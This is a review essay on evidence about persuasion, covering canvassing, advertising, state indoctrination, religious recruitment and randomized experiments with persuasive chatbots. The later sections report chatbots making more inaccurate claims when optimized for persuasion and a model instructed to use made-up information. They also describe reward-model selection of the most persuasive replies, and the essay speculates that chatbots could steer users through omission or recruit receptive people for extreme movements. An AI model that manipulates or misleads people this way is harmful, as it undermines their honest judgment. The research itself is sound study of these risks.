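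Kalla and Broockman (2019) argue in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* that people resist arguments because giving in means admitting they were wrong and can make them feel manipulated. You have less to defend if a canvasser asks for your opinion and doesn't condemn it. If the canvasser tells you that immigrants are a small share of the population, you can answer that they will still compete for jobs, but it is harder to argue with a story about what happened to the canvasser's friend. The canvasser then asks what you make of the stories. Ideally you draw the conclusion yourself and say it aloud, so that it becomes your own argument.

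They tested part of this explanation in Tennessee and California in 2018, with conversations about immigrants living in the country without authorisation. Some voters got the full conversation, in which canvassers asked them about a time when someone had shown them compassion. Others got the same talking points and answers to common misconceptions, but no exchange of stories. Two further experiments, in four other cities, again measured attitudes towards transgender people. One compared the full conversation with a version in which the only story was a video about a stranger, and the other tested the conversation by telephone. The table gives each effect in standard deviations, averaged over all follow-up surveys.

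| Conversation | Effect on people who answered | Effect on people who began the conversation | Last survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender people, Miami | 0.16 | 0.22 | 3 months |
| Immigrants, stories and arguments | 0.08 | 0.12 | about 4.5 months |
| Immigrants, arguments only | 0.02 (not distinguishable from zero) | 0.03 | about 4.5 months |
| Transgender people, personal stories and video | 0.08 | 0.10 | 1 month |
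| Transgender people, video story only | 0.08 | 0.10 | 1 month |
| Transgender people, by telephone | 0.04 | 0.08 | 1 month |

The immigration trial is the most informative of these because the arguments had a detectable effect only when the canvassers added stories. The full conversation also lasted about twice as long (11 minutes against 5), so some of its advantage could have come from the extra attention. Kalla and Broockman reply that length made no clear difference in the video experiment, where the conversations lasted 10.5 and 7.7 minutes. That gap is smaller, so their reply is only partly convincing.

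The full conversation raised support for policies favourable to immigrants by 0.11 SD after a week, and about 70% of that effect remained after three to six months (0.08 SD). This was during the 2018 midterm campaign, when President Trump was repeatedly warning voters about a caravan of migrants approaching the border.

The video experiment suggests that voters don't need to tell a story of their own, although this had seemed central in Miami. *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023) credits "perspective-getting", or hearing about the experiences of someone from the other group. The canvasser's identity seems to matter little. Transgender and other canvassers did about equally well, and *Shared Demographic Characteristics Do Not Reliably Facilitate Persuasion in Interpersonal Conversations* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) bases the conclusion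 in its title on eight experiments. If persuasion depends on a good story and hardly at all on who tells it, a machine might be able to persuade voters this way. Researchers have begun to test this, for instance in *Deep canvassing using AI*.

#### Failures and costs

The later trials had about half the effect of the first, or less. Kalla and Broockman had expected a drop, because the new organisations had less experience of long conversations. Any programme that expanded quickly would have the same difficulty. INDY Week, a North Carolina newspaper, reports that the two researchers found no effect in their one experiment on abortion. Perhaps people's opinions on abortion depend less on how they feel about an unfamiliar group, so the stories change them less. Brock-Petroshius and Gilens (2025) tested the method on attitudes to prison and punishment in *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral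 Attitudes?* They found that canvassers could discuss racism openly and still build support for policies on racial equity, but they too warned that the method "is not a panacea".

Deep canvassing is also slow. In the immigration trial, canvassers reached only 2,374 of the 7,870 people on their lists, or 30%, and about 70% of those assigned the full conversation finished it. The full conversation raised the share of people who supported a typical pro-immigrant policy by 2.2 percentage points, an estimate just short of statistical significance. At that rate, a campaign gains one supporter for every 45 people who answer the door. Conversations averaged 11 minutes, so each new supporter takes roughly eight hours of talking, not counting walking, training and unanswered doors. *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents* (Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the expense of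 deep canvassing as a reason for trying it with software.

So deep canvassing is evidence that attitudes towards such groups can change, and it shows that a different technique can succeed where a standard script fails. It doesn't show that human persuaders have managed to change attitudes across a whole electorate.

### Compliance techniques and commercial advertising

Salespeople and fundraisers often want only a "yes" on the spot. One of several methods psychologists have studied is to do the person a small favour first, so that they feel they owe something in return. But Jerry Burger and colleagues found in 1997 that this sense of obligation had weakened considerably after a week.

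Another method is to make a small request, such as signing a petition, before a larger one, such as a donation. In reviews, the average correlation between using this technique and getting agreement is about 0.15 to 0.17, so it accounts for only 2% to 3% of the variation in who agrees. In nearly half of the studies in one review, the technique made no difference or made people less willing.

The reverse order may work better, with the persuader first asking for something so large that the target refuses, then asking for what they wanted all along. When Oliver Genschow and colleagues repeated the classic experiment in 2021, this raised agreement from 34% to 51%. That increase of half is well above the 30% improvement that Kokotajlo said would make an AI coach a big deal. However, an earlier review by Thomas Feeley and colleagues found that the technique gets people to say yes without reliably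 getting them to do what they agreed to. A coach that learned from immediate answers could therefore become very good at getting promises that people may not keep.

Social pressure can have a larger effect that is just as shallow. In Solomon Asch's experiments, people were asked which of several lines matched another in length, after hearing a group of actors unanimously choose a wrong one. They went along with the group about a third of the time. When a single actor disagreed with the group, this fell to between 5% and 10%, so most people who had conformed had probably not come to see the lines differently.

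Commercial advertising is a poor guide to deep change, because buying a different toothpaste requires hardly any change of belief. Yet its measured effects are still small. Bradley Shapiro, Günter Hitsch and Anna Tuchman (2021) estimated how television advertising affected sales of 288 consumer brands in the United States. For the median brand, doubling the advertising would raise sales by about 1%, and more than 80% of the brands lost money on the last dollar they spent on advertising.

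People tend to like a thing more with repeated exposure, but in experiments the liking peaks after about 10 to 20 exposures and then declines, and people tire of advertisements sooner. Repeating a false statement also makes it seem truer, even to people who know better. This effect is weaker but still measurable after a month, and it also seems weaker for strongly held political beliefs.

In the best-known story of a secret advertising technique, the market researcher James Vicary claimed in 1957 to have increased sales of Coca-Cola by flashing messages at cinema audiences too briefly for them to notice. He later admitted he had made it up, and a 1996 review of 23 studies found little or no effect from subliminal advertising.

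### Close elections and persuadable groups

An average effect near zero can still decide a close election. In 2000 George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. If Kalla and Broockman's best guess of one voter in 800 were right, a campaign that contacted a million people would persuade 1,250 of them. No practical field experiment could distinguish an effect of that size from zero, so the experiments can rule out large effects much more confidently than small ones that could decide a close election.

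Most of the experiments also measure the effect of only one additional contact, so they might miss tiny effects that add up over a long campaign. Coppock and colleagues found that advertisements worked about as well in battleground states, where people see far more of them, as elsewhere, which is some reason to think the effects accumulate. The New Republic notes that no candidate will stop advertising to test this. Kalla and Broockman suggest that a party could instead randomise its whole strategy across legislative districts.

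Averages can also hide persuadable groups. Suppose a visit moves 5% of voters by 20 percentage points and has no effect on the rest. The average effect would be 1 point, but the typical standard error in Kalla and Broockman's 2016 experiments was 2 or 3 points. Kalla and Broockman would most likely have reported no effect, even though a campaign that could identify the right 5% could canvass them very effectively.

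Something like this seems to have happened in North Carolina in 2016, when Working America left leaflets at voters' doors about the Republican governor's support for an unpopular law on which toilets transgender people could use. Black voters moved towards his Democratic opponent, but white voters moved away from the Democrat. The organisation had not foreseen this and took many white voters off its lists. In *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters*, a summary for campaigners, Kalla and Broockman estimate that choosing targets by experiment gained 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race and 9.3 per 100 in a Senate race elsewhere. These figures are less secure than the estimates of zero effect. In their research paper, Kalla and Broockman describe the later, targeted canvassing as a comparison without random assignment, which requires stronger assumptions.

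Finding those persuadable voters took large experiments early in the campaign, which few organisations can afford. The operator of a chatbot with millions of users could run them cheaply, but would still have to check that the people identified in the summer remained persuadable in November.

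## Long-run influence by schools, states, media and religious groups

Schools, governments, television channels and religious communities can influence people for years, while a canvasser has only a few minutes with each voter. Some can also keep rival messages out. Several have changed people's deeper views, which sceptics say hardly ever move. But researchers could rarely assign this kind of influence at random, so most of the estimates are less reliable than those for leaflets and doorstep visits.

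### Schools in Nazi Germany and in China

The Nazi regime used every school subject to teach racial hatred. It also made children join the Hitler Youth, whose official handbook gave 45 of its 105 pages to racial ideology. Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, looked for the effects more than fifty years later. They used a German social survey that asked seven questions about Jews in 1996 and 2006, with answers on a scale from 1 to 7. Their data cover 5,300 people in 264 towns and cities.

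People counted as committed antisemites if they answered 6 or 7 to all three questions that the survey asked only about Jews, such as whether Jews have too much influence in the world. The share was 5.8 percentage points higher among people born in the 1930s than among everyone else (3.6%). Their average answer to all seven questions was also more hostile, by 0.35 points (about 0.3 SD). That is larger than the average effect in any of the deep canvassing trials, and they answered half a century after the teaching stopped. Some of the questions were about equal rights and Jewish neighbours, so the difference was not confined to a single opinion.

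The main threat to this inference is that people born in the 1930s shared not only their schooling but also a childhood during the bombing, the defeat and the hunger that followed. Someone born in 1939 was only six when the war ended and had hardly been to school. Voigtländer and Voth reply that preschool children already favour their own group, and that memoirs describe indoctrination at the age of five or six.

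Men born in the 1920s are another difficulty, because they spent more years under the regime but were no more likely than other people to be committed antisemites. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that the most fanatical volunteered for the Waffen-SS and died in the war. In support of this, they find that fewer men of that age survived in places with more antisemitic activity. Their explanation is plausible, but it means the results depend partly on who lived long enough to answer a survey in 1996.

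Wartime hardship explains the differences between towns less easily. Openly antisemitic parties ran in German elections between 1890 and 1912, long before the Nazis. The estimates imply that being born in the 1930s raised a person's chance of being a committed antisemite by about 4 percentage points in towns where those parties had won no votes, and by about 8 where they had won 10% of the vote. The regime apparently persuaded children most easily where their parents and neighbours already shared the prejudice.

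Radio seems to have added little. Voigtländer and Voth found almost no link between the number of radio subscribers per head in a town and how antisemitic its 1930s generation became. They found the same for cinema seats and Nazi party members. This is a weak test of radio propaganda in general, since children in towns with few radios still heard the same message at school every day. It is better evidence that an extra channel adds little when the message is already everywhere.

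China offers a better comparison because pupils only a year apart there studied different textbooks. Between 2004 and 2010, one province after another adopted new politics textbooks for the last three years of school, which the government had designed partly to shape pupils' political views. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and ideology*, surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University students from 29 provinces. Suppose trust in officials rose by 3 points between two successive year groups in a province that switched textbooks, and by 1 point between the same year groups in provinces that did not. Their method would attribute the other 2 points to the textbooks.

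Students who had used the new books trusted officials more, thought bribery less common, considered China more democratic and were warier of free markets. These shifts were around 0.1 to 0.2 SD, and about as large among older students as among those who had just left school. Trust in banks, charities and foreign investors did not change, so the books had not made people more trusting in general.

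The new books did not shift every attitude the way the government wanted. Students' attitudes to the environment moved, if anything, in the opposite direction. The effects on their sense of national identity and their political activity were too small to distinguish from zero. Students who had used the new books did own fewer stocks and bonds, which fits their greater suspicion of markets.

Only 18.6% of the students answered the survey, but response rates differed by less than 2 percentage points between those taught the old and new curricula. A bigger worry is that students may have learned what to say without believing it. Cantoni and colleagues avoided taboo subjects and questions that resembled exam questions, and many students were openly critical, with 65% rating their trust in local government at 3 or lower out of 5. However, all the students attended one elite university, and most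 had got in by doing well in exams based on these textbooks. The study also compares two versions of official teaching, so it can't measure the effect of either version compared with having neither.

These students knew that the Party had political reasons for what it taught, and they could find other opinions online, but neither fully protected them from its influence. Even if people are as vigilant as Mercier believes, knowing that a speaker has an agenda does not always keep them from being persuaded.

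### News that people would not otherwise have seen

People who can find other opinions don't necessarily look for them. Two members of the same team, Chen and Yang (2018), tested this in Beijing in *The Impact of Media Censorship*. They recruited about 1,800 students at two universities and set aside the 331 who already used software to get round China's internet censorship. They gave a random two-thirds of the rest such software free for 18 months. They also encouraged some of these students to read foreign news for four months. They first sent newsletters about foreign websites for two months, then ran four quizzes that paid $2.50 for a correct answer, which students could find on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition.

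Access alone had almost no effect. Only 55% of the students who received the software without encouragement activated it, whereas 86% of those who won a free video-streaming account activated that within a week. Even the students who used the software regularly spent almost no time on foreign news. The quizzes increased that time, but the newsletters did not. After the payments ended, the encouraged students continued to read the *New York Times* for an average of 3.4 minutes a week more than students who had only the software.

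That comes to about three hours of reading over the thirteen months before the final survey. Yet students who got both the software and the encouragement became more sceptical of the government and more pessimistic about the economy. They were also more likely to plan to study abroad, though no more likely to protest. Chen and Yang ranked all the students on a combined measure of knowledge, beliefs, attitudes and intended behaviour. The median student in this group rose from the 47th to the 55th percentile, which is roughly 0.2 SD if the scores follow a bell curve. When the free subscription ran out, 23% of the group paid to renew it.

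About a quarter of the participants had dropped out by then, but at similar rates in every group. The students might have hidden their real opinions, so Chen and Yang asked some of them about trust in the central government in a way that concealed each person's answer. An estimated 69.7% of this group did not fully trust it, compared with 68.9% of those they asked directly, so self-censorship was probably small, at least at the start. It is harder to know whether people outside elite universities would respond the same way.

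The students in this experiment ignored the information when it was merely available, but it changed their views once they had a reason to look. This supports the sceptics' doubts about whether information reaches people, but counts against their doubts about whether people accept it. "We need to tell people where to look," Yang concluded in a summary by the American Economic Association.

Broockman and Kalla ran a similar experiment with viewers who seemed much harder to persuade. Columbia Journalism Review (2022) reports that they recruited roughly 800 regular viewers of Fox News, the conservative American channel, who said they watched it for 14 hours a week, and 92% of whom called themselves Republicans. The researchers offered more than 300 of them $15 an hour to watch its more liberal rival CNN instead, and quizzed them to check that they did. Those who received the offer averaged nearly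 six hours of CNN a week during September 2020.

Despite their partisan loyalty, the viewers learned from CNN and some of their attitudes became more moderate, according to *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, a summary of the paper that Broockman and Kalla published in 2025. Broockman and Kalla explained part of the effect to Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, as "partisan coverage filtering", in which a channel reports or omits information depending on whether it helps the channel's side. On this account, the viewers changed partly because they heard news that Fox had left out.

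The change seems to have faded soon after the payments ended, and most of the viewers went back to Fox. PolitiFact quotes Broockman as saying that partisan media are powerful partly because their audiences "don't want to watch alternatives". The students in Beijing may have kept reading because they found they had underrated the source, whereas American Republicans had known about CNN for decades and had already decided against it.

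The main weakness of the Fox experiment is that the people who reported more moderate views were being paid by the researchers to watch CNN. The researchers also never told anyone to stop watching Fox, so the treatment was not a clean switch from Fox to CNN.

### Religious recruitment and "brainwashing"

A residential religious group can control more of a person's day than any broadcaster can. Barker's *In God's Name* reports that guests at the Unification Church's weekend workshops near London had very little chance to talk to one another without a member present. Members were likely to accompany them even to the bathroom.

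Many people called this brainwashing. The idea spread further after November 1978, when more than 900 followers of the preacher Jim Jones died in a mass suicide and murder at Jonestown, in Guyana. Some parents paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap their adult children and hold them until they gave up their new faith. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, reports that the academics who supported the theory were mostly psychologists and psychiatrists, while most sociologists rejected it. Its supporters relied heavily on former members, especially those who had been deprogrammed. Former members who left by choice condemned the groups much less.

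Barker's findings contradicted a strong version of the theory, that the church's methods were irresistible and irreversible. Only one workshop guest in ten joined, and most of those later left without outside help. *Tuna-fishing Messiah* (Sexton, 1984), a review of Barker's book, reports that about 4% of the guests were full-time members two years later. In *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980), the psychiatrist Marc Galanter found a similar joining rate of 9% at the church's 21-day workshops, where 71% of the guests left after the first two days.

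Defenders of the theory reply, with some justification, that a technique can be powerful without working on everyone, and that 4% is a lot. Out of every thousand people who came for a weekend, about forty were working full-time for the church two years later instead of pursuing their studies or careers. The canvassers in the immigration trial gained about twenty-two supporters for a policy from every thousand people who answered the door, and supporting a policy demands far less than full-time church work.

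But the two figures aren't really comparable, because Barker had no control group. Those who joined were often idealistic young people from middle-class families who were already looking for a religious answer to the world's problems, and some might have joined another movement instead. To measure the workshop's own effect, Barker would have had to turn away some applicants at random and follow them as well. Deception also helped the church recruit. Sexton notes that 18% of its American members did not realise whose church it was until after they joined.

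The children of members are stronger evidence against irreversible control. They were in the church from birth, yet Barker found twenty-five years later that the vast majority of the first group to grow up in it had left. The German result is similar in that about nine in ten of the Germans born in the 1930s were not committed antisemites. In both cases, a childhood of indoctrination left a minority of firm believers once the surrounding society disagreed.

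Religious groups may still have a strong influence on the people who stay. Barker got to know a woman she calls Amy, who went to some yoga classes in her early twenties and ended up in prison for her part in an attempted hijacking. The group that ran the classes separated her from her family and discouraged close friendships between members, so she had nobody to check her doubts with. She came to believe that its leader spoke to her in dreams, although he almost certainly didn't know she existed. "I'd have followed anyone who gave me attention," she told Barker. A single case can't show how often this happens, but it shows how an average could miss the most dangerous changes. The Unification Church also remained small. Barker (2018), in *The Unification Church*, thinks it unlikely that the church ever had more than a few thousand members in the West during the late 1970s and 1980s.

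### Parents, partners and friends

Galanter's guests who joined the group had weaker personal ties outside it than those who dropped out late in the course, but were no more attached to the group or convinced by its teaching. Friends and relatives may therefore protect people against a persuader, although people with weak ties could also differ in other ways that Galanter did not measure.

How much friends influence each other is hard to measure because people choose friends who already agree with them. Friends also tend to live in the same places and follow the same news. To isolate influence, researchers need to change what one person knows or believes and then see whether the friend changes too.

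Chen and Yang could measure influence between roommates because they randomly chose which students in a dormitory room got software for uncensored internet access. When a student read foreign news and knew about a censored event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about that event correctly. This is evidence of influence on knowledge of facts, not on opinions. Chen and Yang calculated that the influence was too weak to spread the news through the whole student population, given how few students had uncensored access before the experiment.

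Children don't choose their parents, so studies of parental influence avoid one problem, that people often choose who influences them. Voigtländer and Voth (2012), in *(Re-) Shaping Hatred*, report evidence that German parents passed antisemitic attitudes on to their children. Their later study shows that such attitudes can survive in one place for more than 80 years. In 1996 and 2006, just over 2% of people were committed antisemites in the third of districts where antisemitic parties had done worst before 1914, compared with nearly 8% in the third where those parties had done best. That gap is about as large as the one between the 1930s generation and everyone else.

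In places where the 1930s generation had become especially extreme, people born after 1945, and even after 1975, were also more antisemitic than the old election results would predict. They had not attended Nazi schools, so they probably learned it from parents and neighbours. Voigtländer and Voth controlled for education, town size and several other factors, but unmeasured, lasting local conditions could still explain some of the pattern.

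No evidence on married couples is as good as the roommate comparison, so the studies of couples that Simon and Altay cite can't establish how much one partner could change the other.

### What a chatbot could supply

The table compares the five main cases. Its last column mixes different kinds of outcome, so only the figures in standard deviations are roughly comparable.

| Influence | Contact | Rival messages | What remained |
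|---|---|---|---|
| Nazi schools and youth groups | Up to twelve years | Very few until 1945 | About 0.3 SD after fifty years or more |
| New Chinese textbooks | Three years | Available online | 0.1 to 0.2 SD up to four years after school |
| Foreign news in Beijing | A few minutes a week for over a year | Domestic media | About 0.2 SD while students still had access |
| CNN for Fox viewers | Six hours a week for a month | Fox, before and after | Probably little |
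| Unification Church workshops | A weekend, then full-time for those who joined | Few inside, many outside | 4% of guests still full-time members after two years |

Long contact helps, but the number of hours accounts for surprisingly little of the lasting change in people's views. The students in Beijing spent less time reading foreign news in a year than the Fox viewers spent watching CNN in a week, yet the students' views seem to have changed more durably. The students kept going back to the new source, while the Fox viewers returned to Fox. A chatbot can provide continuing contact cheaply as long as people want to use it, and it can bring up subjects they would never have looked for, which took paid quizzes in Beijing.

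Trust can also grow with use. After reading foreign news for a while, the encouraged students trusted it more and were willing to pay more for access. An assistant that is usually right about recipes and train times could gain trust in a similar way, as Barnes expected. People who use AI companions may come to trust them for other reasons.

It is less certain how much youth matters. The clearest lasting changes were in schoolchildren and students, and the church's recruits were mostly in their twenties, but none of these studies gave the same treatment to people of different ages. The Fox viewers show that committed adults can change too, at least for a while. People of every age use chatbots, so if children turned out to be much easier to influence, that would matter more for the products that more children use.

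A chatbot would find it hardest to cut its users off from rival sources. It can't close a border or surround users with believers, and users can ask a competing chatbot or a friend. It could partly isolate people who rely on it to select and summarise their news, since they wouldn't know what it had left out. A government that controlled the schools, the media and the permitted chatbots could do much more, because it could make pupils use an assistant and test them on the assistant's answers.

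Existing beliefs mattered in several of these cases too. The Nazi regime had most success where antisemitism was already common, and the Unification Church appealed to young people who were already searching for something like it. A chatbot that remembers years of conversations could identify receptive people better than a teacher or a missionary can. This would make the chatbot more dangerous as a recruiter for extreme movements, but would not help it much in persuading people who firmly disagree.

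## Experiments with a single chatbot conversation

Most experiments with persuasive chatbots allow about ten minutes to change people's views, whereas schools and newspapers had months or years. Researchers can learn little from them about the effects of longer contact. But because participants are randomly assigned to chatbots, researchers can measure the effect of those ten minutes much more reliably than anyone can measure the effect of a school.

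### The standard design

Nearly all of these experiments follow the same steps. In the largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 British adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant passed a short writing test, rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with three statements about one political issue, and explained their view in their own words. The researchers then randomly assigned participants either to talk to a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular position or to join a control group. Participants had to take at least two turns with the chatbot and could take up to ten, and afterwards they rated the same statements again.

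The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, adjusted for their starting ratings. The control group matters because people's answers change even when nobody argues with them. In an experiment on conspiracy theories in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), some participants chatted with an AI about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs. Their belief in the conspiracy theory they had named still fell by 1.4 points. Belief fell by 14.6 points among people whose chatbot argued against their theory, so about 13 of those points were due to the argument.

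The size of the effect also depends on whom the chatbot talks to. Hackenburg's chatbots argued for their assigned position even if the participant already held it, and the average effect was 9.4 points. Among participants who initially disagreed, it was 15.2 points. In some other teams' experiments, the chatbot always argues against the participant's existing view, so those results are more comparable to the 15.2-point figure.

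In the second experiment in *Just the Facts*, 5.1% of those assigned to the debunking conversation dropped out before the final rating, compared with 2.4% of the control group. If the chatbot had annoyed those who left, excluding them would exaggerate its effect. Costello and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis assuming that nobody who dropped out had changed their mind, and the effect was still 12.5 points.

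### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three studies between December 2024 and May 2025, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. They first tested whether a conversation with a model persuades people more than a message it wrote. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points further than a 200-word message by the same model, making it 41% more persuasive. For GPT-4.5, the advantage was 3.6 points, or 52%.

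An earlier American study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), found no such advantage. GPT-4 tried to persuade about 3,700 people on immigration or on teachers' political views in the classroom. Some participants read a general message, and others read one customised to their background and beliefs. A third group had a six-turn argument with the model. The last group had a "motivational interview", in which the model offered no arguments and tried to draw out participants' own reasons for changing their minds. Most of these approaches shifted attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points. Neither conversation nor customisation clearly beat the general message, although the study was large enough to detect a gap of about 2 points. The interview was often the least effective of the four.

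The two results may be compatible, because much of the benefit of conversation probably comes from how much relevant material it delivers, and less from the back-and-forth. Argyle and colleagues checked that the core arguments were much the same in every version, whereas a conversation in Hackenburg's studies could include far more material than a 200-word message. *Just the Facts* fits this explanation, because a single message that answered the participant's own reasons kept about 79% of the effect of a full dialogue.

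Hackenburg and colleagues then varied the model, its training, its instructions and the information it had about the participant. The table shows how much each change added to the effect, in points on the 0 to 100 scale.

| Change | Added effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power used to train the model | 1.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
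| Training open models to imitate successful conversations | 0.3 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Choosing the most promising of 12 replies, open models | 2.3 |
| Choosing the most promising of 12 or 20 replies, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

The figure for computing power comes from a line fitted through models ranging in size from one small enough for a laptop to Grok 3. On that line, a hundredfold increase in computing power beyond the largest models of early 2025 would add only 3.2 points. The two versions of GPT-4o, which are thought to be the same size, differed by more than that. The difference came from post-training, the stage in which a developer shapes how a model responds after it has learned from a mass of text. Among the commercial models, which companies had post-trained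 in different and undisclosed ways, size had no reliable relationship with persuasiveness.

The researchers also tried post-training aimed directly at persuasion. In one method, they trained open models to copy about 9,000 of the most successful conversations from the first study, but this barely helped. The other method used a reward model, a second AI system that scores the chatbot's replies. They trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict, from the exchange so far, how much the participant's opinion would change. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest.

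This method raised the effect of a version of Meta's Llama with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from about 6 points to about 9, as much as the older GPT-4o. People with modest equipment could therefore build a chatbot about as persuasive as a leading commercial model from the year before. The commercial models gained little from the method, possibly because their drafts were too similar for choosing among them to matter.

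This is the closest thing so far to the rapid feedback on which Kokotajlo based his hopes for persuasion tools. The gain of two points is modest. Hackenburg and colleagues expect the method could do better, because their reward model only chose between replies that followed the same strategy. The model also learned only from ratings people gave right after the conversation.

Using personal information increased persuasion less than almost anything else the researchers tried. They put the participant's starting opinion and reasons into the instructions, and also trained models and reward models on details such as age, education and party. No version increased persuasion by more than a point. This counts against the common fear that AI will persuade people mainly by profiling them, at least with the kind of data that fits in a survey. But even a chatbot without a profile can respond to what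 the person has just typed, so these comparisons don't show that responding to someone's own reasons is useless.

### Facts as the means of persuasion

In each conversation the model also followed one of eight randomly assigned strategies. Simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible produced an effect of 8.3 points, and telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence produced 10.6. Appeals to the participant's moral values and an imitation of deep canvassing both did worse than the simple instruction. The imitation is a poor test of what canvassers do at the door, because although the model was told to draw out the participant's views before arguing, storytelling was a separate strategy, and a chatbot has no experience of prejudice to describe.

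The most persuasive strategies led the models to make the largest number of checkable claims. Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, compared with fewer than 10 under the other strategies. Across all conditions, the number of claims per conversation accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasiveness.

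Later models don't fit this pattern so neatly. In the comparison of seven frontier models by Chen and colleagues, 19,145 Americans discussed either the minimum wage or college tuition for undocumented immigrants. Chen and colleagues reused Hackenburg's instruction to rely on information and found no overall advantage. It raised the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from about 17 percentage points to 20, but cut that of GPT-5 from 20 to 11. (These are changes in the share of people who took the chatbot's side, so they look larger than movements on a rating scale.)

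Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5, when left to choose its own approach, often urged people to take actions such as signing a petition or calling a representative. Opinions changed more in conversations where it did this more, while citing numbers and sources made no difference. However, a model may well suggest a petition only after someone seems to agree, in which case the suggestion would be a sign that persuasion had already worked.

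A better test of whether facts matter is to remove them, as *Just the Facts* did in its first experiment, with 1,290 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. The normal chatbot reduced belief by 10.9 points. One told to persuade without evidence or reasoning reduced it by only 3.8, even though it told many more stories and made more appeals to empathy. Chen and colleagues caution that banning facts may make a model worse in other ways too. Still, when Costello and colleagues told a chatbot only to inform people, not persuade them, it did as well as the normal version.

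Including facts may matter more than how many there are. In the same experiment, a chatbot that kept its answers short made about 18 claims per conversation, while the normal one made 26. At Hackenburg's rate of 0.3 points per claim, the brief chatbot should have done about 2.5 points worse than the normal one. It did 2.7 points better, and the range of plausible values (from 1.5 points worse to 6.9 better) excludes a loss that large. Perhaps a model that has to be brief drops its weakest claims first.

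Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average persuasive effect in the late 2025 round, at 18.7 percentage points, followed by GPT-5 at 15.6, Gemini 3 at 14.7 and Grok 4 at 11.8. Claude's lead is uncertain because its results varied a lot between topics and sides. In the earlier round, on immigrants' tuition, the chatbots averaged 20.3 points and a campaign video 13.5.

Chen and colleagues attribute the persuasiveness of these models to recent gains in general ability, but their evidence for this is thin. Grok 4 scored very well on difficult academic tests when it came out and was still the least persuasive, which again suggests that how a company trains its model matters more than the model's general ability. The companies' safeguards made almost no difference, since a model refused to argue as instructed in only one conversation in the second round.

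### Why the more persuasive chatbots were less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to pick out 466,769 factual claims that the models had made. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. Two professional fact-checkers also rated a sample, and their scores correlated with the AI's at 0.84. About 81% of the claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate.

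Accuracy mostly fell where persuasiveness rose. When the newer GPT-4o had instructions to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. It was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the older, less persuasive version. Choosing replies with the reward model cost the open models about 2 points of accuracy. (Training them to imitate successful conversations made them more accurate, but no more persuasive.)

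False claims do not seem to persuade better than true ones, even though they can be made as convenient as the argument requires. In one condition the researchers told a large Llama model to use made-up information, and it became no more persuasive. Conditions with more false claims weren't more persuasive either, once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The falsehoods seem more likely to be a by-product of pressure to keep producing facts. David Rand, one of the study's senior authors, suggested to Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, that a model under this pressure eventually runs out of true ones. The reward model did not penalize falsehoods, because it scored replies only on how far they would move the participant.

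The test with made-up information was weak, though. Telling Llama to deceive raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test provides little evidence about a chatbot that lies freely. Fact-checking also doesn't catch a chatbot that misleads by leaving things out.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive a chatbot could be with every advantage combined. They used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive, based on the AI model, training, instructions and personal data used in each. These conversations shifted opinions by an average of 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Nearly 30% of the claims in them were inaccurate. The shift among opponents, about a quarter of the scale, is far larger than any in the campaign experiments, but 500 conversations is a small sample and participants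 didn't have to seek them out.

### Presidential elections

Human campaigns have the hardest time changing votes in general elections, and in American ones their average effect on vote choice is close to zero. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reported on experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland in which each participant talked to a chatbot that argued for one of the two main candidates.

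The first column of figures, from Waldron's account, shows how far opposing voters moved towards the chatbot's candidate on a 100-point scale. The second shows the difference, in percentage points, between the share of people who would vote for the candidate after talking to the candidate's chatbot and the share who would after talking to the rival's. It includes the candidate's existing supporters.

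| Chatbot's candidate | Opponents' rating | Intention to vote for the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Harris, United States | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| Trump, United States | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Carney, Canada | about 10 | 8.4 |
| Poilievre, Canada | about 10 | 9.8 |
| Trzaskowski, Poland | about 10 | 9.5 |
| Nawrocki, Poland | about 10 | 6.3 |

The voting figures would overstate what one campaign could gain alone, because they combine the effects of two chatbots supporting opposing candidates. Support for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points from before to after a conversation with the pro-Harris chatbot, and support for Trump rose by 1.4 points with the pro-Trump chatbot. In Canada, the corresponding increases were 5.0 points for Carney and 7.2 for Poilievre.

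Besides converting some people, each chatbot in the United States made its own candidate's supporters say they were more likely to vote, by about 2.5 points on a 100-point scale. More than half of the participants had put their chances of voting at 100% beforehand, and the gain came mainly from the others. Neither chatbot detectably discouraged the other candidate's supporters from voting.

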